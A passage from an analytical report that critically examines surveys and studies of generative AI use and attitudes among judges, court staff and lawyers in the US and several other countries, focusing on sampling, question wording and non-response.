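Better information about the non-respondents would narrow the range. If the researchers had picked 100 of the 390 at random and telephoned until all of them answered, the range of 78 points would have shrunk to a margin of about 7 points either way, with no guesswork about the rest. An easier check would be to compare judges who answered at once with those who answered after the last reminder, assuming that late respondents resemble people who never respond. Usage records from Westlaw and Lexis could show whether judges use those companies' tools, but not whether they use ChatGPT on their own phones.

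### State courts in 2025 and 2026

Most American judges sit in state courts, and the evidence about them is weaker. The Thomson Reuters Institute surveys them in partnership with the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that provides research and training to those courts. The Institute's *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025) covers 443 people who answered online between 26 March and 15 April 2025. Judges and law clerks, whom the Institute counts together, made up 59%. Most of the rest were administrators, clerks of court and other staff.

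In this group, 17% said their court was using generative AI, and another 17% said it planned to within a year. But 70% said their court did not allow employees to use AI tools for court business, including 66% at state courts and 83% at county and municipal courts. Three quarters said their court had provided no AI training.

The only published answers to the question about permission are yes and no. Someone whose court had never discussed the matter might well have chosen no, so the 70% probably includes such courts as well as those with real bans. The Institute's text describes the 17% as courts using generative AI now, but according to a note on the chart, it counts technology in place for at least twelve months, which would leave out newer tools. Respondents may also have missed AI inside software they already had. In *Courts remain slow to AI adoption* (2025), the Institute's Zach Warren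 points out that more than 80% of these courts had case management, document management and electronic filing systems, and that the makers of these systems were quickly adding generative AI to them. A court could therefore forbid AI and still use software that includes it.

The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) drew on 116 respondents and two focus groups, and this time included information on personal use. It says that "an overwhelming majority" already used AI in their work in some capacity, mostly through public chatbots such as ChatGPT. Just over 10% said their court had integrated AI tools into its operations or workflows, 17% said it planned to within a year, and more than 70% said it had neither integrated them nor planned to within a year.

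Individual use therefore ran far ahead of institutional adoption. The 2023 surveys found that courts and firms had adopted almost none of the tools, but they did not count the people who used ChatGPT on their own. When the Institute asked about this, most of the staff in its sample said they did. Their courts had not necessarily forbidden it. About half the respondents worked at a court with an AI policy, guiding principles or a governance committee, and some of those policies may well permit public chatbots.

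"In some capacity" includes even slight use, however. About a third of respondents said that they were not at all knowledgeable about AI, so some of the users must have been among them. The uses also differed from the federal pattern. Drafting and editing were the most common, followed by legal research, although about half of the judges and law clerks used AI for research. Much of the difference is probably because administrators and clerks write many letters and notices that don't decide cases. A few people already used the tools in place of a colleague. One judge who had lost a law clerk to budget cuts used AI to transcribe hearings and compare the material with case law.

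A second difference is that federal judges used legal-specific tools more than public chatbots. Access may fully explain this, since judges' offices often have Westlaw or Lexis and a clerk at the filing counter has less need for them. But the federal researchers also listed each product by name, which can remind judges of tools they would otherwise not have mentioned.

### Why the two years are not a trend

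The fall in reported adoption from 17% in 2025 to just over 10% in 2026 doesn't show that courts are giving up on AI, because the survey questions were different. In 2025 respondents said whether their court had generative AI, as one item in a list of technologies. In 2026 they said whether it had integrated AI tools into its operations or workflows, which is a stricter test. A court that had bought some chatbot licences could count as an adopter under the 2025 question but not under the 2026 one.

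The respondents were also different people, the sample was about a quarter of the size, and the mix of judges, administrators and technology staff may have changed. Neither sample was random. Even if both had been, the difference of 6 or 7 points from the year before would have a margin of error of about 7, because "just over 10%" of 116 people is only 12 or 13. The share whose court provides AI training rose from 25% to 39%, which the Institute calls an improvement. That rise is too large for chance alone, but having more technology staff in the sample could have produced it.

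The growth from 3% in November 2023 to 17% in the spring of 2025 is more believable. Both figures come from lists of court technology, and chance is very unlikely to explain a 14-point difference between samples of 223 and 443.

Thomson Reuters' *U.S State Courts are cautious about GenAI* (2025) added the 17% who used generative AI in 2025 to the 17% who planned to, and predicted that barely a third of these courts would be using it a year later. The 2026 figure is less than a third of the predicted share. Plans may have been delayed, as is common with court technology, but the shortfall could also be due to changes in the question and sample, so nobody can now check the forecast.

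In April 2026 Minnesota Lawyer, a legal newspaper, quoted Michael Navin, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, as saying that adoption was "real, but it's early", and that he saw no overwhelming use of AI by judges. His impression and the survey's "overwhelming majority" can both be right, because he was talking about judges and the survey covered all court staff, including anyone who had used ChatGPT to edit an email.

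### Thirteen early adopters

Surveys like these measure how many people use the tools but show little about how they use them. In October and November 2025, a joint research group of the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute interviewed 13 state and federal judges from ten states for an hour each. Amy Cyphert, a law professor who co-wrote the resulting report, says in WVU Today's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* (2026) that people had talked plenty about guidance and risks but had little data on what judges did.

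The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* reports that all 13 interviewees used generative AI. The researchers had looked for early adopters, so the interviews can't show how common use is, but they are useful for their detail.

Judges mostly used AI for low-risk work, such as planning courses and speeches or transcribing meeting notes. Some went further and had it summarise long filings, suggest questions for oral argument or, only after they had decided the case, help draft an opinion. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that several compared the tool to a judicial intern and gave it only questions to which they already knew the general answer. All 13 insisted that the judge must make the decision.

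Several of these experienced users avoided AI for legal research, the most popular task among the federal judges, because they had concluded that checking every case took as much time as the tool saved. The disagreement may come from different tools, since a legal database links its answers to real cases, which makes checking faster. It could also come from different purposes, since a judge who only wants an introduction to an unfamiliar subject has less to check than one who wants an answer. The time saved depends on how long checking takes, which a survey that counts users does not measure.

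Butler, *Reimagining justice*, from the Thomson Reuters Institute, describes a webinar in which Judge Braswell, the founder of the judges' consortium, explained one way of working with AI. Braswell loaded the procedural rules and standing orders that apply in the Colorado court into an AI tool and told it to answer only from those documents, cite the rule each time and say when it did not know the answer. The judge also uses AI to put legal points into plain language for people without lawyers, but not to draft the written summaries of decisions that they receive. Braswell worries less about invented cases than about bias, which is harder to notice. For example, an AI tool asked for the legal framework in a job discrimination case may lean towards the employer's side, because the large firms that defend employers publish more articles.

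Braswell and Cyphert opposed rules that would force judges to disclose their use of AI. Braswell argued that such rules would discourage judges from experimenting and learning, and preferred that judges explain their use voluntarily. This argument is somewhat persuasive while so many judges are still trying the tools for the first time. But without disclosure, the parties in a case may never learn that the judge used AI, and researchers have to rely on what judges choose to report.

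## What do judges in other countries report?

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, ran a survey on AI use in courts from September 2023 to April 2024. In draft guidelines for courts, UNESCO (2024) reports that 93% of respondents were familiar with AI, 44% had used it for work, and 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training on it. International organisations cite the 44% as the figure for AI use in the world's courts.

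UNESCO surveyed its own network of judges, court staff, prosecutors, lawyers and legal researchers. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) reports that 563 people in 96 countries replied. That is fewer than six per country on average, which is too few to compare countries. The 44% covers all the groups surveyed, not just judges. UNDP, the UN's development agency, correctly cites it as a share of "judicial operators", a phrase readers could easily take to mean judges.

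People in a UNESCO network may well know more about AI than their colleagues. In this sample, 31% called themselves experts or very familiar with AI, and another 41% said they were moderately familiar. Half of the users had used AI only once or used it monthly, so about 22% of all respondents used it more often.

The most useful result is that at least 35% of respondents had used AI at work without, as far as they knew, any guidelines or training from their organisation, since 44% had used it and only 9% reported such help. Individual use was therefore already ahead of institutions when the Thomson Reuters Institute was still asking only what firms and courts had adopted. UNESCO writes guidelines and offers judges an online course, so it has an interest in reporting a shortage of both, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. Satterthwaite (2025), the UN's expert on judicial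 independence, later described the same pattern in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, telling the General Assembly that individual judges were using AI tools "often on an ad hoc basis".

### Colombia

Colombia's Superior Council of the Judiciary, which governs the country's courts, surveyed all court personnel from 11 to 26 July 2024. It asked whether they had used an AI program that made their work easier or quicker. Slightly more than 8% of the workforce (3,152 people) answered, and 29% of them said yes. The share who had ever tried a tool was probably higher, because someone who had tried ChatGPT and found it useless could truthfully have said no.

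Gutiérrez and Peralta had already surveyed people on a 50-hour AI course that ran from January to May 2024. About 1,400 people signed up voluntarily, roughly a third of whom were judges. Of the 1,391 who answered at the start, 34% had used some AI tool for work and 26% had used generative AI. Of the 824 who answered at the end, 56% had used some AI tool for work and 44% had used generative AI. Gutiérrez and Peralta conclude that the course may have led many people to try AI at work for the first time, and that lack of training had been holding them back.

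The share of respondents who used AI rose from 34% of 1,391 at the start to 56% of 824 at the end, but the number of users barely changed, from about 473 to about 461. The number who used generative AI was about 362 both times. The shares may have risen just because people who didn't use AI skipped the second questionnaire, which was optional. Gutiérrez and Peralta show that the two groups had a similar mix of ages, genders and jobs, but people of the same age and job can differ in their interest in AI. They could not match the two sets of answers person by person, which would have shown whether individuals had started using AI.

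The number of daily users rose from about 70 (5%) to about 140 (17%), an increase that people dropping out cannot explain. The course, or something else that happened in those months, probably led some people to use AI more often, but it is unclear whether this also produced many new users.

Colombian staff mostly used general-purpose tools. In the course survey, ChatGPT appeared in 128 answers about which systems they used at work, Copilot in 56 and Gemini in 16. More than 80% of users relied on free versions. The most common purpose was finding case law, which 59% of chatbot users mentioned, followed by finding legislation. The English guidance warns judges against this use, but very few people said they used the answers unchecked (4% at the start of the course and 1% at the end). They may have underreported this because the people asking also taught the course.

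In December 2024 the Superior Council told court personnel to avoid free versions of general-purpose chatbots, which most users had been relying on a few months earlier. The surveys came before the rule, so they don't show whether anyone stopped using the free versions.

### Brazil

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, sent a questionnaire to every active judge and court employee in May and June 2024. About one in ten judges replied (1,681), as did 16,844 employees. According to Gutiérrez and Peralta's summary of the results, 70% of the judges thought generative AI was helpful for finding case law, but only 15% used it for that purpose. Among employees, the figures were 60% and 11%.

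These figures measure the gap better than the well-known 82% and 3%, because the same people answered about the same task and about their own work. For judges the gap is 55 percentage points, or wider if the 15% is a share of AI users rather than of all judges. It is still a gap between what people believe AI can do and whether they use it, and a judge may think a chatbot helpful for finding cases but have good reason not to rely on it.

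More recently, Motta (2026) reported in the Veja magazine article *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* that judges' use of AI has risen sharply and that only 5.5% of them systematically disclose it, according to the Council's data. If the 5.5% is a share of all judges, that total includes some who use no AI and have nothing to disclose.

The other judges are not necessarily breaking a rule. *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) explains that Brazilian judges may choose whether to mention generative AI in a ruling, but the courts' internal systems must record its use automatically. A judge can therefore use AI without telling the parties, although the court should, in principle, have a record of it.

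Camargo (2026), in *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos*, reports a much higher figure for Brazil, with AI used in 94% of the judiciary. The figure appears to count courts and other judicial bodies, so a court with hundreds of judges would be included even if only one department used one AI system.

### Portugal

*Surveying Judges about artificial intelligence* (Martinho, 2024) asked Portuguese judges how much software should be allowed to do. The survey ran from 27 March to 25 April 2023. The Supreme Court, the appeal courts and the council that governs the lower courts emailed the questionnaire to their judges. Martinho kept 279 responses after excluding people who had not consented or had left too many questions blank.

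The central questions divide a judge's work into four phases: gathering legislation and case law, analysing the information and arguments, selecting the best decision, and writing it up. For each phase, judges chose which of five levels of automation would lead to the fairest outcome. At the lowest level for writing, only the judge can prepare the decision. At the next level, software drafts a text that the judge can accept, edit or reject. At the highest level, the software writes the judgment and sends it to the parties, and the judge looks at it only if somebody appeals.

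For gathering information, 21% of the judges preferred one of the two highest levels of automation, compared with about 3% for each of the other phases. The judges were generally more open to AI that assists than to AI that decides. However, they were more open to automation in selecting the decision than in analysing the information, which is unexpected because selecting the decision sounds closer to the core of the job. Martinho suggests that they were thinking of what AI does best. Some may instead have taken "selection" to mean sorting through material.

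Most of the judges also expected AI to make the law more mechanical, with standard procedures applied to the facts and little room for principles or special circumstances. Martinho reports that 85% believed this and 63% were worried about it. The 85% leaves out 17 judges who expected the change and welcomed it. With them, the total from the published counts is 254 of 279 judges (91%). But three of the four answer options were ways of agreeing, which may have encouraged agreement.

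Supreme Court judges were overrepresented in the sample, which Martinho considers representative. The respondents included 12% of lower-court judges, 19% of appeal judges and 54% of Supreme Court judges. Based on those percentages, Supreme Court judges made up about 12% of the sample but only 3% of the three groups combined. Martinho also scored each judge's openness to technology and took the bell curve of scores as a sign that the sample leaned neither way, but the scores of a group of enthusiasts can also form a bell curve, around a higher average.

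The survey doesn't report how many judges use AI themselves, and its questions describe imaginary software. It therefore measures only whether judges think such software would be acceptable. Few Portuguese judges can have had much experience with LLMs at the time.

### The United Kingdom

In 2025, Erin Solovey, Brian Flanagan and Daniel Chen held three one-hour group discussions with 12 British judges to study what they call judges' curiosity about AI. For their paper, *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, they recorded the discussions and sorted the comments by theme, but did not measure curiosity or count AI users. Five of the judges sat on the UK Supreme Court, five on the High Court, one on the Court of Appeal and one in the County Court. Only the County Court judge came from the high-volume lower courts, where the participants thought AI could save the most time.

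The study is mainly about attitudes, but the researchers also asked the judges whether they had used AI, at work or elsewhere. Several had tested a tool on cases they knew well. One received an invented citation and a plausible summary that stated the opposite of the actual decision. Another tried Copilot on a set of documents and thought it did very badly. These judges count as users if that includes anyone who has ever tried a tool, but the experience had put them off.

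The judges distinguished between cases as well as tasks when they said what AI should do. Some could imagine an AI tool settling a £500 dispute over a used car, but not deciding whether to send someone to prison or take children from their parents. One thought that human involvement in sentencing for minor offences did harm, because each judge's preferences affect the result. The Portuguese questionnaire mostly asked about cases in general. Judges thinking of a serious case would have rejected automation at the decision stage, but might have answered differently about a parking fine.

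Twelve judges are too few to show how common any of these views is. The UK Judicial Attitude Survey, which University College London runs for the judiciary, could show this because nearly all salaried judges take part. In the most recent survey, held from 13 June to 19 July 2024, 94% of salaried court judges responded (Judiciary of England and Wales, *Judicial Attitude Survey 2024*, 2025). Dominitz and Manski's worst-case range for any result would therefore be only 6 percentage points wide, compared with 78 for the survey of American federal judges.

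The survey seems to have included few or no questions about AI, despite this advantage. *2024 UK Judicial Attitude Survey* (Thomas, 2025) reports the results for Northern Ireland. Its chapter on technology covers equipment, internet access, technical support and remote hearings. The list of 14 changes that judges could say they were concerned about doesn't include AI either. One question on AI in a survey like this would give a better estimate of judges' use than any now available.

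The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), an evidence review by a British charity that funds social research, notes that judges in England and Wales now have Microsoft Copilot on their official computer platform. This shows institutional adoption, but not how many judges use the program.

### South Korea and Shenzhen

Judges also come across AI in what other people file. South Korea's Supreme Court surveyed judges about this from 6 to 16 October 2026. IANS's *About 80 pct of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents* (2026), a news agency report, says that 196 of the 360 judges surveyed, or 80.7%, had seen citations of precedents that do not exist. But 196 is 80.7% of 243, not 360, and the percentages for false laws and false academic works also fit a base of 243. If none of the other 117 judges had seen an invented precedent, the share would be 54%, still a majority.

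IANS's statement that 164 judges had cited false precedents "themselves" is probably a mistranslation. The same sentence counts 136 judges who had seen lawyers do it, so the 164 are most likely judges who had seen it done by parties representing themselves. The survey measures exposure to other people's mistakes and doesn't show whether Korean judges use AI. Nearly 92% of respondents wanted institutional measures against fake citations, but judges who use AI could want those too.

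The court in Shenzhen, in southern China, installed an LLM system for its judges. Liu and Li (2024) report in *How Do Judges Use Large Language Models?* that the judge first reaches a provisional decision, the system then writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. The paper's evidence is a case study of the system and an experiment with judges, not a survey of opinions. Liu and Li were concerned that generating reasons for a decision the judge has already made could reinforce the judge's first impression, including any error in it. The experiment gave mixed results.

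High use in Shenzhen would be weak evidence that its judges accept LLMs. When a court builds a tool into how it produces judgments, even sceptical judges may use it. In Colombia, by contrast, most users had found a free chatbot themselves and chosen to use it. English judges are in between, because their institution supplies a tool but they can apparently ignore it.

### Which differences between countries hold up

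| Who answered | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 563 people in UNESCO's network, 96 countries | September 2023 to April 2024 | Any AI tool for work | 44% |
| 1,391 Colombian court personnel starting an AI course | Early 2024 | Any AI tool for work | 34% |
| 824 Colombian court personnel finishing the course | About May 2024 | Any AI tool for work | 56% |
| 3,152 Colombian court personnel | July 2024 | An AI tool that made the job easier or faster | 29% |

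The 29% from Colombia is hard to compare with the 62% of American federal judges who had used an AI tool by December 2025. The American survey came 17 months later, prompted respondents with a list of products, and covered only judges, while most of the Colombian respondents were probably not judges. Within Colombia alone, the figure ranged from 29% to 56% in a few months, depending on who answered and how the question was asked. That range is nearly as large as the difference between the two countries.

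Non-response also makes it hard to compare countries. Only about 8% of Colombian court personnel replied, so the share who use AI could be anywhere from about 2%, if none of the others use it, to 94%, if all of them do. The same calculation for American federal judges gives a range that falls entirely within the Colombian one. The surveys don't show that judges in one country use AI more than judges in another.

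The choice of tools differs more clearly. Colombian personnel could name any product and mostly named ChatGPT, while American federal judges most often used Westlaw's AI. Access to paid legal tools may explain this difference too. Nationality probably doesn't, because staff in American state courts also relied mainly on public chatbots. The shares of judges who use AI to find case law, 59% in Colombia and 15% in Brazil, may not be comparable, because the Colombian figure counts only chatbot users and the Brazilian one may count everyone surveyed.

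Differences in what courts provide and allow are much more certain, because they are on record and don't depend on who answers a survey. English judges have Copilot on their official platform, and the court in Shenzhen uses an LLM in drafting judgments. Colombia discourages the use of free chatbots. Brazil lets judges choose whether to mention their use of AI in rulings but requires courts to log it.

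The judges in these studies mostly agree that a person should decide cases. Only about 3% of the Portuguese judges wanted high automation after the information-gathering phase, the British judges wanted a person to decide any serious case, and all 13 American early adopters insisted on making the decision themselves. The studies used an anonymous questionnaire, group discussions and individual interviews, which have different weaknesses, so the method is unlikely to have produced the agreement. The agreement may not extend to small claims, which some of the British judges were willing to let a machine decide.

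## What do practising lawyers say, and how many use the tools?

Lawyers in small practices can choose their own tools, while judges mostly depend on a court administration to buy or approve them. The companies that sell software to these lawyers survey them every year. The longest series of surveys comes from the Thomson Reuters Institute, which has asked since its law-firm survey of March 2023 whether people should apply generative AI to their work and whether their organisation uses it.

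### Acceptance and use from 2024 to 2026

The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2024 Generative AI in Professional Services* (2024) surveyed 1,128 people in law, tax, risk management and government in January and February 2024. About 330 worked at law firms and 190 in company legal departments. Of those at law firms, 51% favoured using the tools for their work, the same share as ten months earlier. Over that period, the share opposed fell from 24% to 19%, and the share undecided rose from 25% to 30%.

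Support then rose. It was 59% at law firms in the 2025 edition, according to The Global Legal Post's *Number of legal professionals using Gen AI jumps sharply over past year*. In the 2026 edition, 62% were in favour, 20% against and 18% unsure, according to Black (2026) in *AI in the legal profession*.

The 2024 edition reported use for law firms and company legal departments combined, so the longest comparison has to combine them too. *Agentic AI following GenAI's growth trajectory in legal* (Warren, 2026) puts the combined share at 14% in early 2024 and 43% in the 2026 edition. *How AI is reshaping the legal profession* (Richter) gives separate figures for the two groups in the last two editions. The table shows percentages of respondents.

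| | January–February 2024 | January–February 2025 | October–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Law firms: should apply it to their work | 51 | 59 | 62 |
| Law firms: organisation uses it | not separate | 28 | 41 |
| Company legal departments: organisation uses it | not separate | 23 | 47 |
| Both groups: organisation uses it | 14 | 26 | 43 |

The "2026" figures are from autumn 2025, only nine months after the previous survey, so use grew faster than the edition years suggest.

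Use also rose faster than support. Between early 2024 and autumn 2025, support at law firms rose by 11 percentage points, while use by firms and legal departments together rose by 29. In the last nine months of that period, for which there are law-firm figures on both questions, support rose by 3 points and use by 13. About 510 people at law firms answered in early 2025. If law firms made up the same 30% of the next sample, about 450 answered then, and if the samples were random, each change would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Chance could therefore explain the rise in support but not the rise in use. Support may have levelled off during 2025 while firms kept adopting the tools.

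Use could triple without anyone changing their mind, because in early 2024 half of law-firm respondents were already in favour of the tools and only one legal respondent in seven reported use. At law firms, the gap between support for the tools and use by the firm fell from 48 percentage points in March 2023 to 31 in early 2025 and 21 in autumn 2025.

The gap between support and use shrinks further if use means what individuals do. In the 2026 edition, 55% of law-firm respondents used public chatbots for work, 38% used general business tools such as Microsoft Copilot, and 35% used products built for their industry. The 62% who approve is only 7 points above the share using public chatbots. Some people who avoid public chatbots must use one of the other tools, so the share using at least one is probably higher than 55% and could exceed 62%.

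Many of these lawyers use the tools often. According to Black, 81% of law-firm users did so at least weekly. If everyone who used a public chatbot counts as a user, at least 45% of all law-firm respondents were weekly users. In the 2025 edition the weekly share among users was nearly 70%, as LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Survey* (2025) reports. (LawSites is the journalist Bob Ambrogi's blog on the LawNext site.)

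There is less evidence that the tools have changed how people organise their work. In early 2025, 29% of respondents in all professions expected generative AI to become central to their workflow within a year. The Thomson Reuters Institute found that by the autumn, the share who said it was already central had risen by three points. The year was not quite over, but the forecast was clearly too high. Over the same months, the share who said their organisation used the tools rose from 22% to 40%.

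### What "using" and "should" leave out

The 2024 edition says that incorporating generative AI "could be one-off usage of public platforms such as ChatGPT", but Warren, writing two years later, describes the same 14% as organisations with an enterprise-wide tool. If respondents counted one-off use, many fewer than 14% had such a tool in early 2024, and firm-wide systems have grown more than the series shows. Warren adds that use at the largest firms and departments is approaching 100%. The 2026 law-firm sample, however, has more respondents from small firms: 45% work at firms of up to ten lawyers and 19% at firms of 180 or more.

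The word "should" is just as broad. Richter reports that in a separate Thomson Reuters survey in 2024, 96% of legal professionals thought that letting AI represent clients in court would be "a step too far", and 83% objected to AI giving legal advice. A lawyer can hold both views and still want an LLM to summarise documents. The three most common uses in the 2026 edition were legal research (80%), document review (74%) and summarising (73%), which all leave the advice to the lawyer.

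Black reports that legal professionals grew more worried about AI's consequences between the 2025 and 2026 editions, even as support for using the tools edged up. The share who saw AI as a major threat to jobs rose from 15% to 24%. The share who saw a major threat from unauthorised practice of law, where software or unqualified people do lawyers' work, rose from 36% to 50%.

The gap between approval and use has reappeared with agentic AI, a newer kind of tool that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as researching a rule, drafting a document and correcting the draft. Warren reports that 47% of legal respondents thought lawyers should use it and 22% thought they should not. At law firms, 16% said their organisation already did. This gap of about 30 points is close to the one for generative AI at law firms in early 2025. Some respondents confused the two technologies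 when they explained their answers, so the 47% may include people who were thinking of ChatGPT.

### How far to trust the trend

The mix of respondents behind these percentages changed between editions. The 2023 law-firm survey covered only midsize and large firms in three countries, while the 2024 edition added Australia and New Zealand and included people in solo practice. The 2026 edition covered 27 countries. The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 83% of respondents in 2024 and 70% in 2026. In 2023, British law-firm respondents were 21 points less favourable than Canadian ones, so a change in the mix of countries could easily move the total by a point or two.

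The 2026 survey also used quotas to get roughly equal numbers of people with different levels of knowledge about AI, while the 2024 method note mentions no such quotas. These quotas can change the result substantially. Suppose 10% of lawyers know a lot about AI, 40% know something and 50% know little, and that 80%, 40% and 10% of these groups, respectively, use it. Then 29% of all lawyers use it, but a sample with a third from each group would give 43%. The quotas can also hide growth in use, because they hold the share of knowledgeable people in the sample steady even as more lawyers learn about AI.

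Among corporate risk staff, reported organisational use rose from 21% to 62% in nine months, while at law firms it rose by about half. The much larger rise among risk staff suggests that different people answered the survey, though companies may have bought a lot of software that year.

Survey results for court staff also differed sharply. In the Institute's court survey of November 2023, 9% thought courts should use generative AI. Two to three months later, at least 40% of the court respondents in the 2024 edition thought it should be applied to their work. There were only about 70 of these respondents, and the Institute had screened out anyone unfamiliar with the technology. Screening alone can't account for the difference, because only 21% of the November respondents were in favour even after excluding those who were unsure. The rest of the difference must come from the question or from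 who was on the list.

None of this is likely to reverse the main result, though the size of the rise is much less certain than its direction. Changes in the sample would have to account for nearly all of the 29-point rise to cancel it, and reported use rose in every type of organisation that Richter lists.

### Why surveys from the same months disagree

In April 2025 LawSites compared the Thomson Reuters figure for legal organisations, 26%, with figures from three other sources. In the American Bar Association's technology survey, about 21% of law firms used legal-specific generative AI. AffiniPay, the software company now called 8am, reported that 31% of individuals and 21% of firms used generative AI. Smokeball, which also sells practice software, reported that 53% of small and solo firms used "AI" in 2024, up from 27% the year before.

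These figures measure different things. The American Bar Association's 21% leaves out ChatGPT. In AffiniPay's survey, the 31% refers to people and the 21% to firms. Smokeball's "AI" may include software that predates LLMs, which would help explain why small firms appear to be ahead of everyone else.

8am and Thomson Reuters ran surveys within weeks of each other in autumn 2025, which allows a closer comparison. From 19 September to 18 October, 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals, nearly all in the United States. LawSites describes the respondents but not how 8am found them. Partners made up 47%, paralegals 24%, and administrative and support staff 12%. Of the respondents, 45% worked in solo practices and 38% at firms with two to five lawyers.

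| Per cent of respondents | 8am | Thomson Reuters, law firms |
|---|---|---|
| Personally use general-purpose tools | 69 | 55 |
| Personally use legal-specific tools | 42 | 35 |
| Firm has adopted general-purpose tools | 46 | not asked this way |
| Firm has adopted legal-specific tools | 34 | not asked this way |
| Firm uses generative AI of any kind | not asked this way | 41 |

The headline figures from 8am (69%) and Thomson Reuters (41%) differ by 28 points. The gap falls to 14 points when both figures cover individuals' use of public chatbots. The remaining gap is harder to explain. Thomson Reuters excluded people unfamiliar with AI, which should have made its figure the higher one. But 8am's sample was almost entirely American, and if it came from the company's own customers, it would include many people who already run their practice on modern software.

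In the table, the difference between individuals and firms in the 8am survey is 23 points for general-purpose tools and 8 points for legal-specific tools. The survey's 69% for individuals often appears next to its 34% for firms, which suggests that half the users work at firms that have adopted nothing, but the 34% covers only legal-specific tools.

Even a 23-point gap between people and firms is odd in a survey where 45% of respondents work in solo practices, because a sole practitioner's use of ChatGPT for work is also the firm's use. If everyone in solo practices had given the same answer for themselves and for their firm, the gap among the other respondents would have to be about 42 points. More likely, some sole practitioners who use a chatbot did not think of their firm as having "implemented" one, and part of the gap would then come from how they understood that word.

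The 8am survey's figures for the number of users are also inconsistent. On one question, 69% said they used generative AI for work, but on another, about frequency, only 19% said they never used it, which would make 81% users. The second question may have covered private use or more kinds of tools. On that question, 28% said they used it daily and another 31% several times a week, so a clear majority were regular users.

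Its trend needs more caution. Use rose from 27% in the 2024 edition to 31% in 2025 and 69% in 2026. The 38-point jump in the last year, after a rise of 4 points the year before, is probably partly due to a change in the questions or the respondents. In the Thomson Reuters series, use of public tools by law firms and legal departments was 27% in early 2024, according to Legal IT Insider's *Just 10% of law firms have a GenAI policy*, and individual use at law firms was 55% in autumn 2025. That doubling over 21 months is fast but believable.

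8am's respondents resemble the American federal judges in their attitudes. Only 54% were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on the profession, while 26% were neutral and 20% pessimistic. More respondents used the tools than were optimistic, so the acceptance–use gap is negative by this measure, and at least 15% of all respondents used the tools without being optimistic. But optimism about the profession's future is a stricter test than approval of the tools for everyday work. Some of these users may be happy with ChatGPT and still worried about their jobs.

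### What New Jersey asked its lawyers

The largest survey has the lowest rate of generative AI use among individual lawyers. New Jersey's court system surveyed the state's lawyers in April 2024, and more than 6,400 completed the survey. New Jersey Courts' *Notice to the Bar* (2024) reports that 14.5% said they currently used generative AI in their legal practice. The Thomson Reuters and 8am figures from about that time are almost twice as high, at 27%.

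The wording accounts for some of this. The New Jersey Courts questionnaire, *Survey on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys*, includes the question "Are you currently using any Generative AI tools or products in your legal practice?" A lawyer who had tried ChatGPT on one memo the previous autumn would answer no. A separate question covers private use, so respondents had less reason to count it as work.

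The New Jersey respondents were also more experienced. More than half had practised for over 20 years, while 31% of those in the 8am survey of 2025 had at least 21 years in the field. The New Jersey survey also did not exclude people who knew nothing about the tools. More than 60% said they knew "a little" about how generative AI works and fewer than 20% said they knew more, which leaves perhaps a fifth who knew less. If none of that fifth used the tools, excluding them would raise the 14.5% to about 18%.

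Some lawyers may have been reluctant to tell a court system that they used ChatGPT, even though the answers were anonymous. Participation was voluntary, and the notice doesn't give the number of lawyers invited, so the large sample doesn't protect against non-response bias. Still, the courts had no product to sell, and lawyers couldn't gain a reputation for being modern by claiming on an anonymous form that they used ChatGPT.

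The questionnaire asked lawyers whether they used generative AI, how often and for what purposes. It also asked how far they agreed that "Generative AI should be used in the practice of law in New Jersey". The courts published the share of users, but not the answers on approval or a cross-tabulation of approval and use, which would have measured the gap between them directly.

### More recent and non-American evidence

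The autumn 2025 figures are now about a year old. LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) describes a newer Thomson Reuters survey, from March and April 2026, in which 74% of 1,816 professionals in 62 countries used AI tools several times a week. The survey covers tax, accounting, compliance and trade as well as law, so the share for lawyers could be lower or higher. Still, use is unlikely to have fallen since autumn 2025.

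Most surveys that cover only lawyers are American. The main recent exception is the 2026 edition of the Thomson Reuters series, in which 61% of respondents were outside the United States. Its charts group respondents by type of organisation, not by country, so the 41% for law firms is an international average that may not describe any particular country.

Clients inside and outside the United States, like the firms' own lawyers, have become more favourable to generative AI. The share of company lawyers who thought their outside firms should use it rose from 44% in 2023 to 58% in the 2024 edition and 59% in the 2025 edition. Yet 71% of corporate legal clients in 2025 did not know whether their outside firms used it. In the 2026 edition, 41% of law-firm respondents said that some clients had told them to use AI and others had told them not to. A lawyer with both kinds of client can use an LLM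 every day and still work on matters where none is allowed.

### The same document under two labels

Lawyers who say they distrust LLM output may have seen bad output, or they may dislike the idea of a machine doing the work. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) tested the second possibility in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* by giving people documents written by humans.

They wrote two one-page documents under Czech law, of about 200 and 250 words, in which a tenant acknowledges owing rent. Each had two versions, one with "AI-generated document" highlighted at the top and bottom and the other with "human-crafted document". Group A saw the short text with the AI label and the long one with the human label. Group B saw the opposite. Because each text carried each label for about half the participants, a difference in quality between the texts could not by itself produce a preference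 for one label.

The researchers reached about 1,200 people through a university mailing and social media. Of these, 89 volunteered and 75 finished (33 lawyers and 42 law students). In early 2024 the participants scored both documents from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) for correctness and for language.

| Average score | Human label | AI label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, everyone | 4.69 | 4.21 | 0.48 |
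| Correctness, lawyers | 4.55 | 4.24 | 0.31 |
| Correctness, students | 4.81 | 4.19 | 0.62 |
| Language, everyone | 4.55 | 3.97 | 0.58 |
| Language, lawyers | 4.33 | 3.88 | 0.45 |
| Language, students | 4.71 | 4.05 | 0.66 |

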